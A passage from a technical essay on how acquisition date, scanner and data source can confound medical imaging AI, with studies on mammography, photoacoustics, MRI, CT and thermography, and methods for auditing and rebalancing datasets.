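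If both sources have the same share of positive cases, the two weights are equal and the loss is at least as large as the gain, so the pooled AUC is no higher than the separate ones. Pooling can therefore also make a model look worse than it is at any single hospital.

*Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization* (2019) recommends measuring performance within each centre and then averaging. Weighting each country by its number of cancers gives the three mammography models scores of 0.884, 0.910 and 0.914, the reverse of their order in the pooled results. Applying the same correction to acquisition periods would leave only the recent images of the invented dataset, because it has no normal images from the early period with which to calculate an AUC.

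### Diagnostic exams and newer scanners

Exam type had a similar effect to country. In the US test set, 10.2% of diagnostic exams showed cancer, compared with 0.9% of screening exams. The country-balanced model scored 0.861 on screening exams and 0.862 on diagnostic exams, but 0.903 on both together. About 61% of the pairs in the combined set consist of a diagnostic exam with cancer and a screening exam without cancer.

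Leaving diagnostic exams out of training removed three quarters of the US cancers (2,617 of 3,467). The AUC for US screening exams still rose from 0.861 to 0.882, but the AUC for US diagnostic exams fell from 0.862 to 0.809. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the hospital wants the model for. Diagnostic exams do carry a higher risk, but the radiologist already knows which kind of exam it is.

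The comparison of scanners comes closest to a confound by acquisition period. Most exams came from two generations of Hologic machines, the Selenia and the newer Selenia Dimensions. The newer machine had a higher share of cancers in both the US (1.2% vs. 0.3%) and the UK (64.4% vs. 29.8%). A network could distinguish the two machines with an AUC of 0.978.

Even the third model generally gave higher scores to exams from the newer machine. It did better when the scanner was associated with the right diagnosis than when it was associated with the wrong one, by 0.083 in the US and 0.102 in the UK. The paradox did not occur, however, because the combined AUC in each country was no higher than the AUC for the older scanner alone.

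The counts help to explain this, because knowing only the scanner would give an AUC of about 0.60 in the US and 0.54 in the UK, compared with 0.88 for knowing only the country in the pooled data. A model can therefore be measurably biased towards one scanner without an inflated score that would make researchers suspect it. The US test set had only 14 cancers from the older scanner, and the team had too few such cases to try balancing the scanners in training.

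### Photoacoustic devices of the same model

The US and UK exams differ in their patients as well as their machines. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, came closer to isolating the effect of the machine. In photoacoustic imaging, laser pulses cause tissue to emit ultrasound, which a probe on the skin records. The researchers examined four devices of the same model, the MSOT Acuity Echo, and found differences in laser energy, sensor noise and the probe's membrane. One device had dead sensors that left streaks in its images. In another, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early.

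Two of the devices had supplied images of 142 healthy volunteers and 153 people with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries, here in the legs. The team realigned the early sensors, filled in dead sensors from their neighbours, filtered out a ring-shaped noise pattern, averaged repeated frames and shifted the skin to the same depth in every image. After these corrections, a network could still distinguish the two devices with an AUC of 1.0. When the network was given only a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, the AUC was 0.98. With a single wavelength of light instead of several, the AUC for a patch of that size was 0.74.

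The researchers then trained networks to recognise the disease. Every training set had 96 people, 48 from each device and 48 with the disease. Only the link between device and disease varied. At a phi of −0.5, 36 of the 48 patients came from one device and 36 of the 48 healthy volunteers from the other. At a phi of 0, each group was split evenly between the devices.

The model trained at −0.5 did well on test data with the same link or a stronger one. Its AUC fell steadily as the link in the test data weakened and then reversed. The AUC of the model trained at 0 stayed about the same throughout.

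Results for each device explain the decline. For the model trained at a phi of −0.5, specificity differed between the devices by 50 percentage points and sensitivity by 31, because it tended to call people from one device sick and people from the other healthy. For the model trained at a phi of 0, the differences were 7 and 13 points. These figures imply that the first model's balanced accuracy would be about 10 percentage points higher on a test set with a phi of −0.5 than on one with a phi of 0. Testing on a random split of its training data would give the higher figure.

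Bender and colleagues also saw bias with a weaker link, at a phi of 0.25, where 30 of the 48 patients came from one device and 18 from the other. The phi between country and cancer was 0.48 in the US and UK screening test set, but the two values are only roughly comparable because phi also depends on how common each class and source is.

The difficulty of detecting the disease relative to recognising the device probably matters too. The devices were perfectly recognisable, while the disease was hard to detect, with an AUC of about 0.77. If a disease is easier to see or a device harder to recognise, the same phi may lower accuracy less.

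The test set had only 64 people, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The two devices were different versions of the model, and devices of the same version might be harder to tell apart. Bender and colleagues warn that a single device can cause the same problem if its sensors degrade or its software changes, particularly when a study enrols patients and healthy volunteers one group after the other, but they did not study time directly.

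### Breast MRI with a complete link

In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) compared several attributes to find out which ones a network would exploit. They trained networks on the Duke breast MRI scans described earlier to separate slices with a tumour from slices without one. For each attribute, they took tumour slices only from patients with one value and tumour-free slices only from patients with another, such as tumour slices from 1.5-tesla scanners and tumour-free slices from 3-tesla scanners. The validation set had the same link between attribute and tumour, but the test set, a random selection of patients, did not.

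Each cell gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50, an older type of image network, followed by that of a vision transformer.

| Attribute linked to the label | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (400 training patients) | 75%, 76% | 77%, 81% |
| Magnetic field strength | 99%, 99% | 52%, 55% |
| Vertical orientation | 100%, 100% | 52%, 52% |
| Ethnicity | 85%, 81% | 72%, 71% |
| Menopausal status | 85%, 71% | 71%, 69% |
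| Type of surgery | 70%, 75% | 74%, 77% |

Field strength matters most here because hospitals often change it when they replace a scanner. Won and colleagues write that people cannot tell 1.5-tesla images from 3-tesla ones by eye. The networks learned to classify every 1.5-tesla slice as containing tumour and every 3-tesla slice as tumour-free. Each test patient contributed slices with and without tumour, so a network that relies on field strength is right about half the time. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times with different patients and again got accuracies of about 100% in validation and 50% in the test.

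A shortage of training images cannot explain this failure, because networks trained on fewer images without any link reached 77% and 79% in the test. The shortage could explain part of the smaller drop for ethnicity, which had the smallest training set.

Dadrast and Usefi (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing*, took all their tumour slices from Duke and all their tumour-free slices from another collection, fastMRI. The link between source and label was therefore total, as it was in the COVID-19 datasets. They tested two networks on a third collection, from several hospitals. Both networks detected more than 99% of the tumour slices, but their accuracy was 50% and 53% because they classified nearly every slice as tumour. The published figures imply specificities of about 1% and 6%.

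When each class included slices from both Duke and fastMRI in training, accuracy on the same test rose to 85% and 89%. The mixed training set was probably also somewhat larger, but this is unlikely to account for such a difference. Both versions of the networks were tested on images from the same unfamiliar hospitals, so unfamiliar scanners alone can't explain why the first version failed.

### Extra cancers from other collections

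Researchers can make a partial version of this mistake when they add cancers from other datasets to a screening dataset that has few. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on mammograms from the screening programme of Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, and obtained an AUC of 0.737. When they added cancers from one or both of two public collections, CMMD and CBIS-DDSM, to the training set, the AUC on the same Canadian test set fell to between 0.620 and 0.644. The drop was larger with both collections than with one.

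Confounding is a natural explanation. All the normal exams were Canadian, but most of the cancer exams probably no longer were, so the classifier could score well in training by recognising which collection an exam came from. Using the same preprocessing and pretrained network, the researchers could identify an exam's collection almost perfectly.

One result does not fit this explanation well. A classifier that recognised the collection should have had a very high AUC on test sets that included cancers from the added collections, but the gains there were modest and no result exceeded the original 0.737. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues attribute the harm more generally to differences between the collections. Their training setup may also have contributed, because they trained only a small final layer and fixed the number of positive cases at 20 in each batch of 80, so the added cancers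 presumably displaced most of the Canadian ones.

### A fixed model on unfamiliar equipment

Accuracy can also drop without confounding, as in de Vries and colleagues' study of a mammography software upgrade. The developer of the commercial AI system they tested had not previously evaluated it on the type of machine that the Scottish screening service used. Although the system's AUC was 0.95, at the preset threshold it recalled 47.7% of 55,916 women, while the screening service recalled 5.0%.

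A high AUC with far too many recalls suggests that scores rose for both healthy women and women with cancer, while their ranking stayed mostly the same. A higher threshold can correct this. The machines were upgraded on different dates, and after the upgrade the monthly recall rate rose from 8–13% to 24–39%, although the AI system had not changed. With a separate threshold for each software version, the system recalled 13.0% of women overall and flagged 91.4% of the cancers that screening had detected.

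Confounding, by contrast, makes the network in the invented example rank many recent cancers below healthy women, because the network never learned to recognise those cancers. Lowering its threshold would catch more of them but also cause more false alarms. The AUC among patients examined on the same machine helps to distinguish this fault from a uniform shift in scores, which would leave that AUC unchanged.

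Such shifts still occur with recent systems. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system did well on 115,973 earlier mammograms but needed a new threshold when researchers ran it at 12 UK sites.

A new threshold is not always enough. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026), Blum, Morant and colleagues ran one commercial system on 22,673 mammograms from three types of machine in a Swiss screening programme. The system scores each exam from 0 to 100. The median score of the cancers found by screening was 75 on the Siemens machines and 74 on the GE, but only 28 on the Philips.

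| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity, one threshold for all machines | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Sensitivity, separate thresholds | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Specificity, separate thresholds | 87.6% | 83.1% | 92.0% |
| Sensitivity of the radiologists | 83.8% | 95.2% | 94.3% |

With its own threshold, the system still missed 8 of the 35 cancers on the Philips machines, while the radiologists missed 2. These numbers are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the system's sensitivity is wide, from 60% to 90%. An executive of the company that makes the system said that most of the system's training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The company has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell whether Philips images were only scarce in training or also contained a different share of cancers.

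## Auditing a dataset before a model is deployed

An audit for confounding by acquisition period can begin before anyone trains a model. The early checks need only a list of diagnoses, dates and machines. Later ones need the images, then the disease model, and finally patients from outside the dataset. The outside patients are best left until last, because a test set becomes less useful each time a team uses it. Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues (2021) point out in *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discourages repeated testing on the same data.

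### Finding the dates

Public datasets often lack usable dates because data holders strip timestamps to protect patients' identities, as Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) note in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*. MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, provides a three-year range for each X-ray instead of a date, so Zhou and colleagues used the midpoint of the range as the year. Their models' accuracy was fairly stable from 2010 to 2018. That may be because little changed at the hospital, or because the ranges smoothed out the changes.

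Acquisition dates given only as three-year ranges can still reveal a large difference in when each class was collected. Suppose the invented dataset gave only the ranges 2011–2013, 2014–2016, 2017–2019 and 2020–2022. All 2,000 normal images and 60 of the cancer images would fall in the last range, and the other 140 cancer images in earlier ones. A predictor given only the range would have an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.90 for one given whether each image predates 2021. But the ranges would not reveal that a hospital had collected its cancer images in spring and its normal images in autumn of the same year.

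Datasets with shifted dates, like EMBED, are harder to audit, but the hospital still has the true dates. It could publish the number of cancers and normal images for each year without releasing any patient's date, as long as it merged years with very few patients.

Some acquisition data can also be estimated from the images. *Extending TotalSegmentator* (2026) describes a model trained on 57,291 CT exams from 2011 to 2025 that estimates several items, including the scanner's manufacturer, the tube voltage and the reconstruction filter. A companion model makes similar estimates for MRI. Accuracy varies by item. The F1 score for identifying whether the patient had received a contrast agent was 0.963 on CT and 0.823 on MRI. An auditor who relies on such estimates should check that they are equally accurate for sick and healthy patients, since a disease that alters the image could also distort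 the estimate.

### Counting each diagnosis by year and machine

The next step is to count the images of each diagnosis by year, machine, software version and exam type. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* distinguishes correlations that make medical sense from those that don't. For example, diagnosis may correlate with patients' age but should not correlate with the choice of slide scanner.

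Counting diagnoses by one variable at a time can miss confounding. Suppose a hospital has machines A and B. In 2021, all the cancer images come from A and all the normal images from B, and in 2022 the reverse is true. If these four groups are the same size, half of the images from each machine and half of the images from each year show cancer, but the machine and year together determine the diagnosis.

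The metadata may also be wrong or missing. Mahmood and colleagues used a public collection of abdominal CT scans whose documentation gave a slice thickness of 2.5 mm, but the file headers listed thicknesses from 0.7 to 7.5 mm. They could not find out which reconstruction method or filter the hospitals had used for either of their two training collections. An empty column in the table therefore doesn't show whether that setting is confounded with the diagnosis. Counting the missing entries by diagnosis can also help, because a field that is blank mostly for cancers suggests that the cancer scans were exported differently.

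### Predicting the diagnosis from the date alone

A *date-only baseline* predicts whether a patient is sick from the acquisition date alone. The simplest version calculates the share of sick patients in each year of the training set, gives each test patient the share for their year as a score, and computes the AUC of these scores.

A baseline that treats each year as a separate category is better than one that fits a rising or falling trend. If half the cancers date from 2013, the other half from 2022 and all the normal images from 2017, a trend gives an AUC of 0.5, while separate categories give 1. With many categories and few patients, however, the baseline can fit chance patterns, so it needs a held-out test set, as an image model does.

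The same method works for other metadata. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, predicted five conditions in the Spanish PadChest X-rays from the patient's sex, year of birth and type of view. The AUC ranged from 0.60 for pneumonia to 0.77 for an enlarged heart. Age and sex affect the risk of disease, so a score like this is not a fault in itself. An image model has to exceed it before anyone can conclude that the image adds information.

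If the date alone gives a high AUC, a model could score well without recognising the disease, although this test does not show whether it does so. A low AUC rules out only the date, so the auditor should repeat the test with the machine, the software version, the exam type and combinations of these.

### Thermal breast images from 2012 to 2020

The date-only baseline was decisive in *Evaluating Federated Vision-Language and Vision-Only Models for Privacy-Aware Breast Cancer Imaging*, the October 2026 study of thermal breast images. The researchers trained five networks to separate normal from sick patients in a public collection. They simulated 20 hospitals that train a shared model without exchanging images. The networks' AUCs ranged from 0.940 to 0.990 on 53 test images from 52 patients.

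The file names contained the acquisition dates, so the researchers could test the year on its own. Its AUC was 0.974. The reason is visible in the following counts for the test set, which can be worked out from the published figures:

| Year | Normal | Sick |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2012 | 15 | 0 |
| 2013 | 13 | 2 |
| 2014 | 1 | 5 |
| 2015–2020 | 0 | 17 |
| All years | 29 | 24 |

Only 2013 and 2014 have both classes, with 21 images between them. Restricting the test to those two years doesn't remove the confound, because most of their normal images are from 2013 and most of their sick ones are from 2014. Year alone still predicts the class with an AUC of 0.821. Of the 696 possible pairs of one sick and one normal image, only 31 have both images from the same year, which is far too few to show whether the networks can recognise disease.

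The sick class was slightly rarer in the test set, and probably in the training set too. The researchers used over-sampling, class weighting and focal loss to balance the classes, and randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured the images during training. None of these methods could add the normal images from 2016 that the dataset lacked.

The networks' scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 to 0.83 with the year and 0.75 to 0.84 with the diagnosis. These figures don't show which of the two the networks used, because year and diagnosis nearly coincide. A network that recognised only disease would also score later images higher. The sample images are more suggestive, because the normal and sick patients in them differ in posture, framing and field of view.

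The scores were also surprisingly high for thermography. The FDA has cleared it only for use alongside a primary test such as mammography, and states that it is not effective for breast cancer screening on its own.

The five networks ranked the patients in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 between pairs of networks. That might look like independent confirmation, but it isn't. Suppose each network's score is the sum of a cue *c* that all of them use and an error *e* of its own. If the errors are independent and equally variable, the correlation between any two networks is

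correlation = Var(c) / [Var(c) + Var(e)]

The formula is the same whether *c* is a tumour or the typical appearance of images from 2012. A correlation of 0.86 would mean that the variance of the shared cue is about six times that of each network's error. Networks trained on the same images tend to learn the same easy cue, so close agreement between them is a reason to check for such a cue.

The researchers also tested the networks on a second public collection, which has no such link between diagnosis and period. A single study imaged all the patients under one protocol, 84 women with benign and 35 with malignant disease. On 24 test patients, the AUCs ranged from 0.504 to 0.637, and every 95% confidence interval included 0.5, so no network demonstrably beat chance. The average correlation between networks was still 0.40.

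The contrast between the collections is consistent with the networks having relied on the acquisition period in the first one, but does not prove that they did. Telling malignant from benign disease is harder than telling sick from normal, and 24 patients are too few to rule out a useful model, since the interval for the best network ran from 0.39 to 0.87.

### Predicting the period from the image

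*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) measures the *utility* and *detectability* of each attribute in a dataset. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis, and detectability is how well a network can predict the attribute from the image.

Both measures are based on mutual information, which is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another:

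I(A; D) = H(D) − H(D | A)

*A* is the attribute, *D* the diagnosis, and *H* the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. In the invented dataset, the uncertainty about the diagnosis is 0.44 bits, and knowing whether an image predates 2021 removes 0.31 bits, or about 71%. Detectability is the mutual information between the true attribute and the network's prediction of it. Drenkow and colleagues also adjust for chance and for the number of categories, so their values are not on the same scale as those in this example.

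The method was applied to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, using malignancy as the diagnosis. Each F1 score in the table is an average over the categories of one attribute.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability | F1, separate network | F1, disease model's features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
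| Image width | 0.048 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

The year had the highest utility, and networks could predict it almost perfectly. They could also predict the original height of the image, even though the researchers had resized every image to the same size. Both attributes are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic.

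To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images and made it as informative about malignancy as the year was. They trained a model and tested it on images in which the mark pointed to the wrong diagnosis, and the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was always visible and always misleading in the test. *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version of the method, used hundreds of models to show that it could detect nearly imperceptible inserted marks.

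A network can also predict the period indirectly, by detecting the disease. In the invented dataset, every image from before 2021 shows cancer, so a good tumour detector would find the early images without using any information about the machine. When a disease affects an image's appearance, Drenkow and colleagues avoid this problem by training a separate predictor on the images for each diagnosis. Here, that would mean comparing early cancers with recent ones, although the tumours may also have changed over the years.

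The last column of the table comes from a test of the disease model. The researchers removed its final layer, froze the rest, and trained a new final layer to predict each attribute. A high score shows that the model's internal features contain information about the year, but not that the model uses the year to diagnose. The disease model was also larger than the separate network, which could explain its higher scores. It is more informative to repeat the test after balancing the data, as Tsue and colleagues did for country in their mammography study.

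Tests on internal features can raise false alarms. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) applied 12 detection methods to artificial features that contained no shortcut, and three reported one every time. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated the false alarms, but would have missed a weak shortcut that only five methods detected. A simple safeguard is to shuffle the dates among patients with the same diagnosis and run the test again. If the score stays well above chance, the test is faulty.

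### Networks trained to detect one cue

If a dataset has no acquisition dates, an auditor can look for typical traces of a change in equipment. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, the 2023 study that found shortcuts in the COVIDx X-rays, looked for such traces in sharpness and contrast.

In one study, researchers took 46,894 normal chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, randomly split them into two groups, and changed the sharpness or contrast of one group. Since no image showed disease, a network trained to separate the groups could learn only that change. They call such a network a shortcut detective.

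Each bias detector had to pass two tests before use. The first used COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, which had collected positive and negative cases at the same hospitals over the same eight months. A detector should be unable to separate the two classes in these images, and the AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. This test also guards against detectors that respond to the disease itself. For the second test, the researchers altered the sharpness or contrast of one class of these images, and all the detectors then separated the classes perfectly.

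On COVIDx, the sharpness detective reached an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detective 0.81. On the other three COVID-19 datasets, the values were between 0.45 and 0.56. The researchers also trained COVID-19 classifiers on COVIDx and on the Henry Ford images and compared their AUCs:

| Training data | Test images from the same dataset | Wisconsin | Valencia | MIDRC (several US institutions) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
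| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

A detective's AUC far below 0.5 is also a warning. In a comparison of real and computer-generated X-rays, the contrast detective had an AUC of 0.05, which becomes 0.95 if its predictions are reversed. Adding generated images to a rare class could therefore introduce a new shortcut.

A clean result applies only to the cue tested. Certification requires a dataset known to be free of that cue, and such a dataset may not exist for a less studied disease.

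### Removing the anatomy

If a model can still diagnose a disease from images with the diseased organ removed, it is probably using something else. Mahmood and colleagues tested this with pancreatic cancer. They took 82 CT scans of normal pancreases from one public collection and 82 randomly chosen scans with pancreatic tumours from another, so the classes were balanced. But the normal scans came from Philips and Siemens scanners and the tumour scans from General Electric ones.

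The researchers made four versions of each scan and trained a separate model on each version. To get the noise, they subtracted neighbouring slices from each other, discarded any patches where a structure was still visible and averaged the rest.

| Version used for training and testing | AUC |
|---|---:|
| Pancreas only | 0.82 |
| Whole scan | 0.95 |
| Whole scan without the pancreas | 0.97 |
| Noise only | 0.98 |

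The model did best on images with no recognisable anatomy. The scanner is the obvious explanation, but a difference in body size between the collections could also have contributed, because larger patients produce noisier scans. All four models did significantly worse on 116 patients from another source, where the cancer and non-cancer scans came from the same model of scanner. Those scans used a different technique, which may account for part of the drop.

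Sourget and colleagues used a similar design on a much larger scale. They trained models on five versions of 93,203 PadChest X-rays: the full image, only the lungs, the image without the lungs, only the rectangle around the lungs, and the image without that rectangle. Even without the rectangle, the models detected pneumonia with an AUC of at least 0.74, compared with 0.60 for the patient's metadata. Models trained on full images did better on images without the lungs than on images of only the lungs.

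Some signs of disease lie outside the lungs, so a good score on images without lungs is not necessarily suspicious. The researchers therefore asked a radiology resident to diagnose a sample of the masked images. The resident found 2 of 35 conditions in the versions without lungs, including an enlarged heart, which was still visible.

Masking can also miss a shortcut that lies within the part of the image doctors use for diagnosis. The same study tested models for detecting glaucoma on 1,345 photographs of the retina from three cameras. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The AUC was 0.78 with only the disc, 0.68 with the full image and 0.58 without the disc, as one would hope. But the AUC of the disc-only models rose to 1.0 when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area for one class. The models were sensitive to the size of the disc, which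 alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

Maps of the image regions that influence a model have a related weakness. They can reveal a local clue, like the bright line in the Gdansk mammograms, but scanner noise covers the whole image, so a map can't localize it.

If no outline of the organ is available, an auditor can scramble the pixels instead. Ong Ly and colleagues did this with X-rays and CT scans, and shuffled their other data in a similar way. Shuffling destroys every shape but keeps the overall distribution of brightness. Models trained on the shuffled data still had an average AUC of 0.73. Ong Ly and colleagues treat the excess over chance as the contribution of shortcuts and subtract it to predict the AUC at another hospital:

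predicted AUC = original AUC − shuffled AUC + 0.5

On average, the formula predicted an AUC of 0.64, while the true average was 0.68. Individual predictions were less reliable. For heart tracings, the formula predicted 0.52, but the true AUC was 0.70. For one chest X-ray collection, it predicted 0.72, but the AUCs on two outside datasets were 0.77 and 0.76, so the original AUC of 0.79 was closer to both.

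Such errors are expected because brightness can carry real medical information, such as signs of obesity, which raises the risk of an enlarged heart. The method also misses shortcuts that depend on shape, such as how a department positions its patients.

### Scoring within each period

An auditor with a trained model can calculate its AUC within each acquisition period, where the period can't help the model distinguish cancers from normal images. They can also compare its AUC on the bias-aligned and bias-conflicting subsets, as Tsue and colleagues did for country. In the invented dataset, the bias-aligned cases are the early cancers and the recent normal images. The bias-conflicting cases would be the recent cancers and the early normal images, but the dataset has no early normal images, so the AUC on this subset can't be calculated.

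A random test set has only about 8 cancers from 2021 and 2022, so an AUC of 0.80 for those years would have a margin of error of about ±0.19, by a standard approximation. Cross-validation would let the team score all 40 cancers from those years and reduce the margin to about ±0.08.

The periods also have to be short enough to limit confounding within each one. The 2013–2014 thermal images span only two years but contain nearly the same confound as the full dataset.

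A team can use a few extra test images to detect confounding that the dataset alone can't reveal. If the team retrieves 30 normal mammograms from the old machine and uses them only for testing, the network described in the previous section would flag all 30, because it treats the look of that machine as a sign of cancer.

### Later patients and other hospitals

The remaining tests use patients from a later period or another place. Using six sources of medical data, only one of which contained images, Zhou and colleagues simulated training a model each year on the data available up to then and using it in every later year. Scores from a random split were mostly higher than those of any model a hospital could have had at the time. Few researchers check for this. At one 2022 conference on machine learning in health care, none of the 23 papers accounted for time in its evaluation.

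A dataset split by date needs a rule for patients with scans from both periods. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) describes a dataset of 961,683 CT and MRI studies from Michigan Medicine, with a cutoff of 1 July 2025. If a patient had studies from both periods, the team kept all of that patient's studies out of training. This prevents the model from recognising a patient, but also puts some older scans in the held-out group. A team that wants to test only on later images would need to exclude those scans.

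In the invented dataset, a cutoff at the end of 2020 would leave no normal images for training. A cutoff at the end of 2021 would work better. If half of the normal images come from each year, the training set would have 180 cancers and 1,000 normal images, and the test set 20 cancers and 1,000 normal images, all from the new machine. The test would measure sensitivity on the machine the hospital uses now, but only roughly, because it would include just 20 cancers.

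Testing a model at another hospital can show that it fails but not why. When Sourget and colleagues tested their PadChest models on American X-rays, the AUCs for full images fell to between 0.56 and 0.72. Models trained only on the lungs, which should have had fewer irrelevant clues to use, did no better on average, so differences between the patients or the labels may have mattered as much as shortcuts. The earlier checks help to narrow down the cause.

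### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

Regulators address this problem only in general terms. The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator have jointly published guiding principles for machine learning. According to Ong Ly and colleagues, the fourth principle is that training and test sets should not overlap and developers should consider how and where the data were acquired. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases and address the data's origin. Neither text specifically requires a breakdown of acquisition dates or equipment by diagnosis.

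The CLAIM checklist comes closer but does not require dates or protocols to be reported separately for each class. The thermal imaging study could have satisfied it by reporting that the images dated from 2012 to 2020.

Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, and concluded that most machine learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them. A table of diagnoses by year, machine, software version and exam type would be a small addition to a paper. For the thermal images, nine rows of counts, one per year, would have revealed the problem.

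## Collecting, matching and weighting images to break the link

If an audit finds that the date or the machine predicts the diagnosis, the team can change which images the model trains on or how much weight each one gets. In the invented dataset, the goal is for cancers to make up the same share of images before and after the start of 2021. The remedies differ mainly in how many of the 200 cancers they leave usable and whether they add the early normal images that the dataset lacks.

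### Collecting both classes together

The surest remedy is to collect cancers and normal images in the same months and on the same machines. A hospital with 20 cancers a year needs ten years to collect 200. Pooling five such hospitals shortens this to two years, provided that each contributes cancers and normal images in about the same ratio. In the prostate biopsy protocol *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, by contrast, the collections selected patients in different ways, so the mix of cancer grades varies with the slide scanner.

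The team can keep all the cancer images but only a random tenth of the normal images from each month. The share of cancers will then vary from month to month only if the hospital's real cancer rate does. A laboratory that digitises old slides should shuffle the classes together before scanning, because the scanner can change between the first batch and the last.

Many researchers select their sick and healthy groups separately, which is known as a case-control design. All 42 studies of tiny brain bleeds reviewed in *Accuracy of Deep Learning in Detecting Cerebral Microbleeds* used this design. The review warns that the two groups may differ in equipment, scan settings or processing.

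A classifier trained on jointly collected COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health did about as well on outside data as on Henry Ford data, unlike one trained on the composite dataset COVIDx. The two datasets also differed in their patients, so the collection method may not explain all of the difference in performance.

### Adding older normal images

A team that has already collected its cancer images can go back for the missing normal ones. In the invented dataset, it could keep all 200 cancers, add 1,600 normal images from 2013 to 2020, and keep 400 of the 2,000 recent normal images, which gives ten normal images per cancer in both periods. The team would need to collect 200 normal mammograms from each year of the earlier period, or about four from each week. To keep all 2,000 recent normal images, it would need 8,000 early ones, because the recent period would then have 50 per cancer.

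Adding a few early normal images is not enough. With 160, one for each early cancer, the rule "before 2021 means cancer" still has an AUC of 0.86. But the dataset now has overlap, so the team can remove the rest of the link by sampling or weighting.

In mammography, a cancer patient's other breast, if healthy, provides a normal image from the same machine and the same day. Using these images means the model has to judge single breasts instead of whole exams, and the healthy breast of a woman with cancer may not be typical of healthy women. These images are therefore better as a supplement to other normal images from the early period than as the only ones.

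Unlike recent normal images, older ones have complete follow-up. But if the team exported the cancer images years ago as uncompressed files and now exports the normal images as compressed ones, a model can use the file format, instead of the machine, as a shortcut to tell the classes apart. Exporting both classes again with the same software avoids this.

### Matching by date and machine

Matching means choosing, for each rare case, one or more normal cases that share certain properties with it. With older normal images available, the team could pick five for each cancer image, all taken on the same machine and within 30 days of the cancer image. That would give 200 cancer images and 1,000 normal images, with the same ratio in every period.

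Five is a reasonable number because the benefit of each further normal image soon shrinks. If the team compares the average of some measurement between *n* cancers and *k* times as many normal images, the variance of the difference is proportional to

1/n + 1/(kn) = (1/n)(1 + 1/k)

The factor in the last bracket is 2 with one normal image per cancer and 1.2 with five, and it never falls below 1. A network does more than estimate an average, so it may still benefit from additional normals, but the number of cancers remains the main limit.

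Recent studies match on different variables. *Breast cancer risk assessment for screening* used five healthy women per case, with the same distribution of age and imaging device. *Explaining transformer-based classification of radiology reports* looked for two control scans for each scan of a patient with Parkinson's disease. Each control had to be the same type of scan, taken within 12 months of the patient's scan, from someone of the same sex and similar age. The study found 1,333 controls for 705 scans, so matching by date is feasible in an ordinary hospital archive. But its model classified radiologists' reports, so the results can't show how date matching affects an image model.

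Matching by age and sex alone can leave cases and controls with different scan dates. *A large dataset of brain imaging linked to health systems data* describes a Scottish collection that matches dementia patients to controls by age and sex and discards patients without a match. Dementia patients also needed a scan from more than a year before diagnosis. The last year of the records can therefore supply scans of controls but no qualifying scans of dementia patients, unless the team applied the same end date to both groups.

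### Matched heart scans from Istanbul

Karimov, Zaim Gökbay and Baş (2026), in *Confounder-Matched Deep Learning on Cardiac CT*, matched children with tetralogy of Fallot, a heart defect present from birth, to children with normal hearts. Doctors usually find and repair the defect in infancy, while children of all ages have heart scans for other reasons. The median age was 0.4 years for the patients and 5.0 for the controls, so a network could have scored well by recognising small hearts.

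All scans came from one CT scanner between 2022 and 2026. The team kept only scans with the same reconstruction filter and slice thickness, then paired each patient with a control of the same sex whose age differed by at most half a year.

| Step | Tetralogy of Fallot | Controls |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scans in the archive | 84 | 123 |
| Scans with the chosen reconstruction | 79 | 69 |
| Scans after matching by age and sex | 42 | 42 |

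Matching removed the age difference but excluded 37 of the 79 remaining patients. The combined model reached an AUC of 0.83, or 0.79 when the team also chose the model's components and threshold inside the cross-validation. Simple measures of heart size and shape reached about 0.65, so either some difference in build remained or the defect itself alters the heart's shape.

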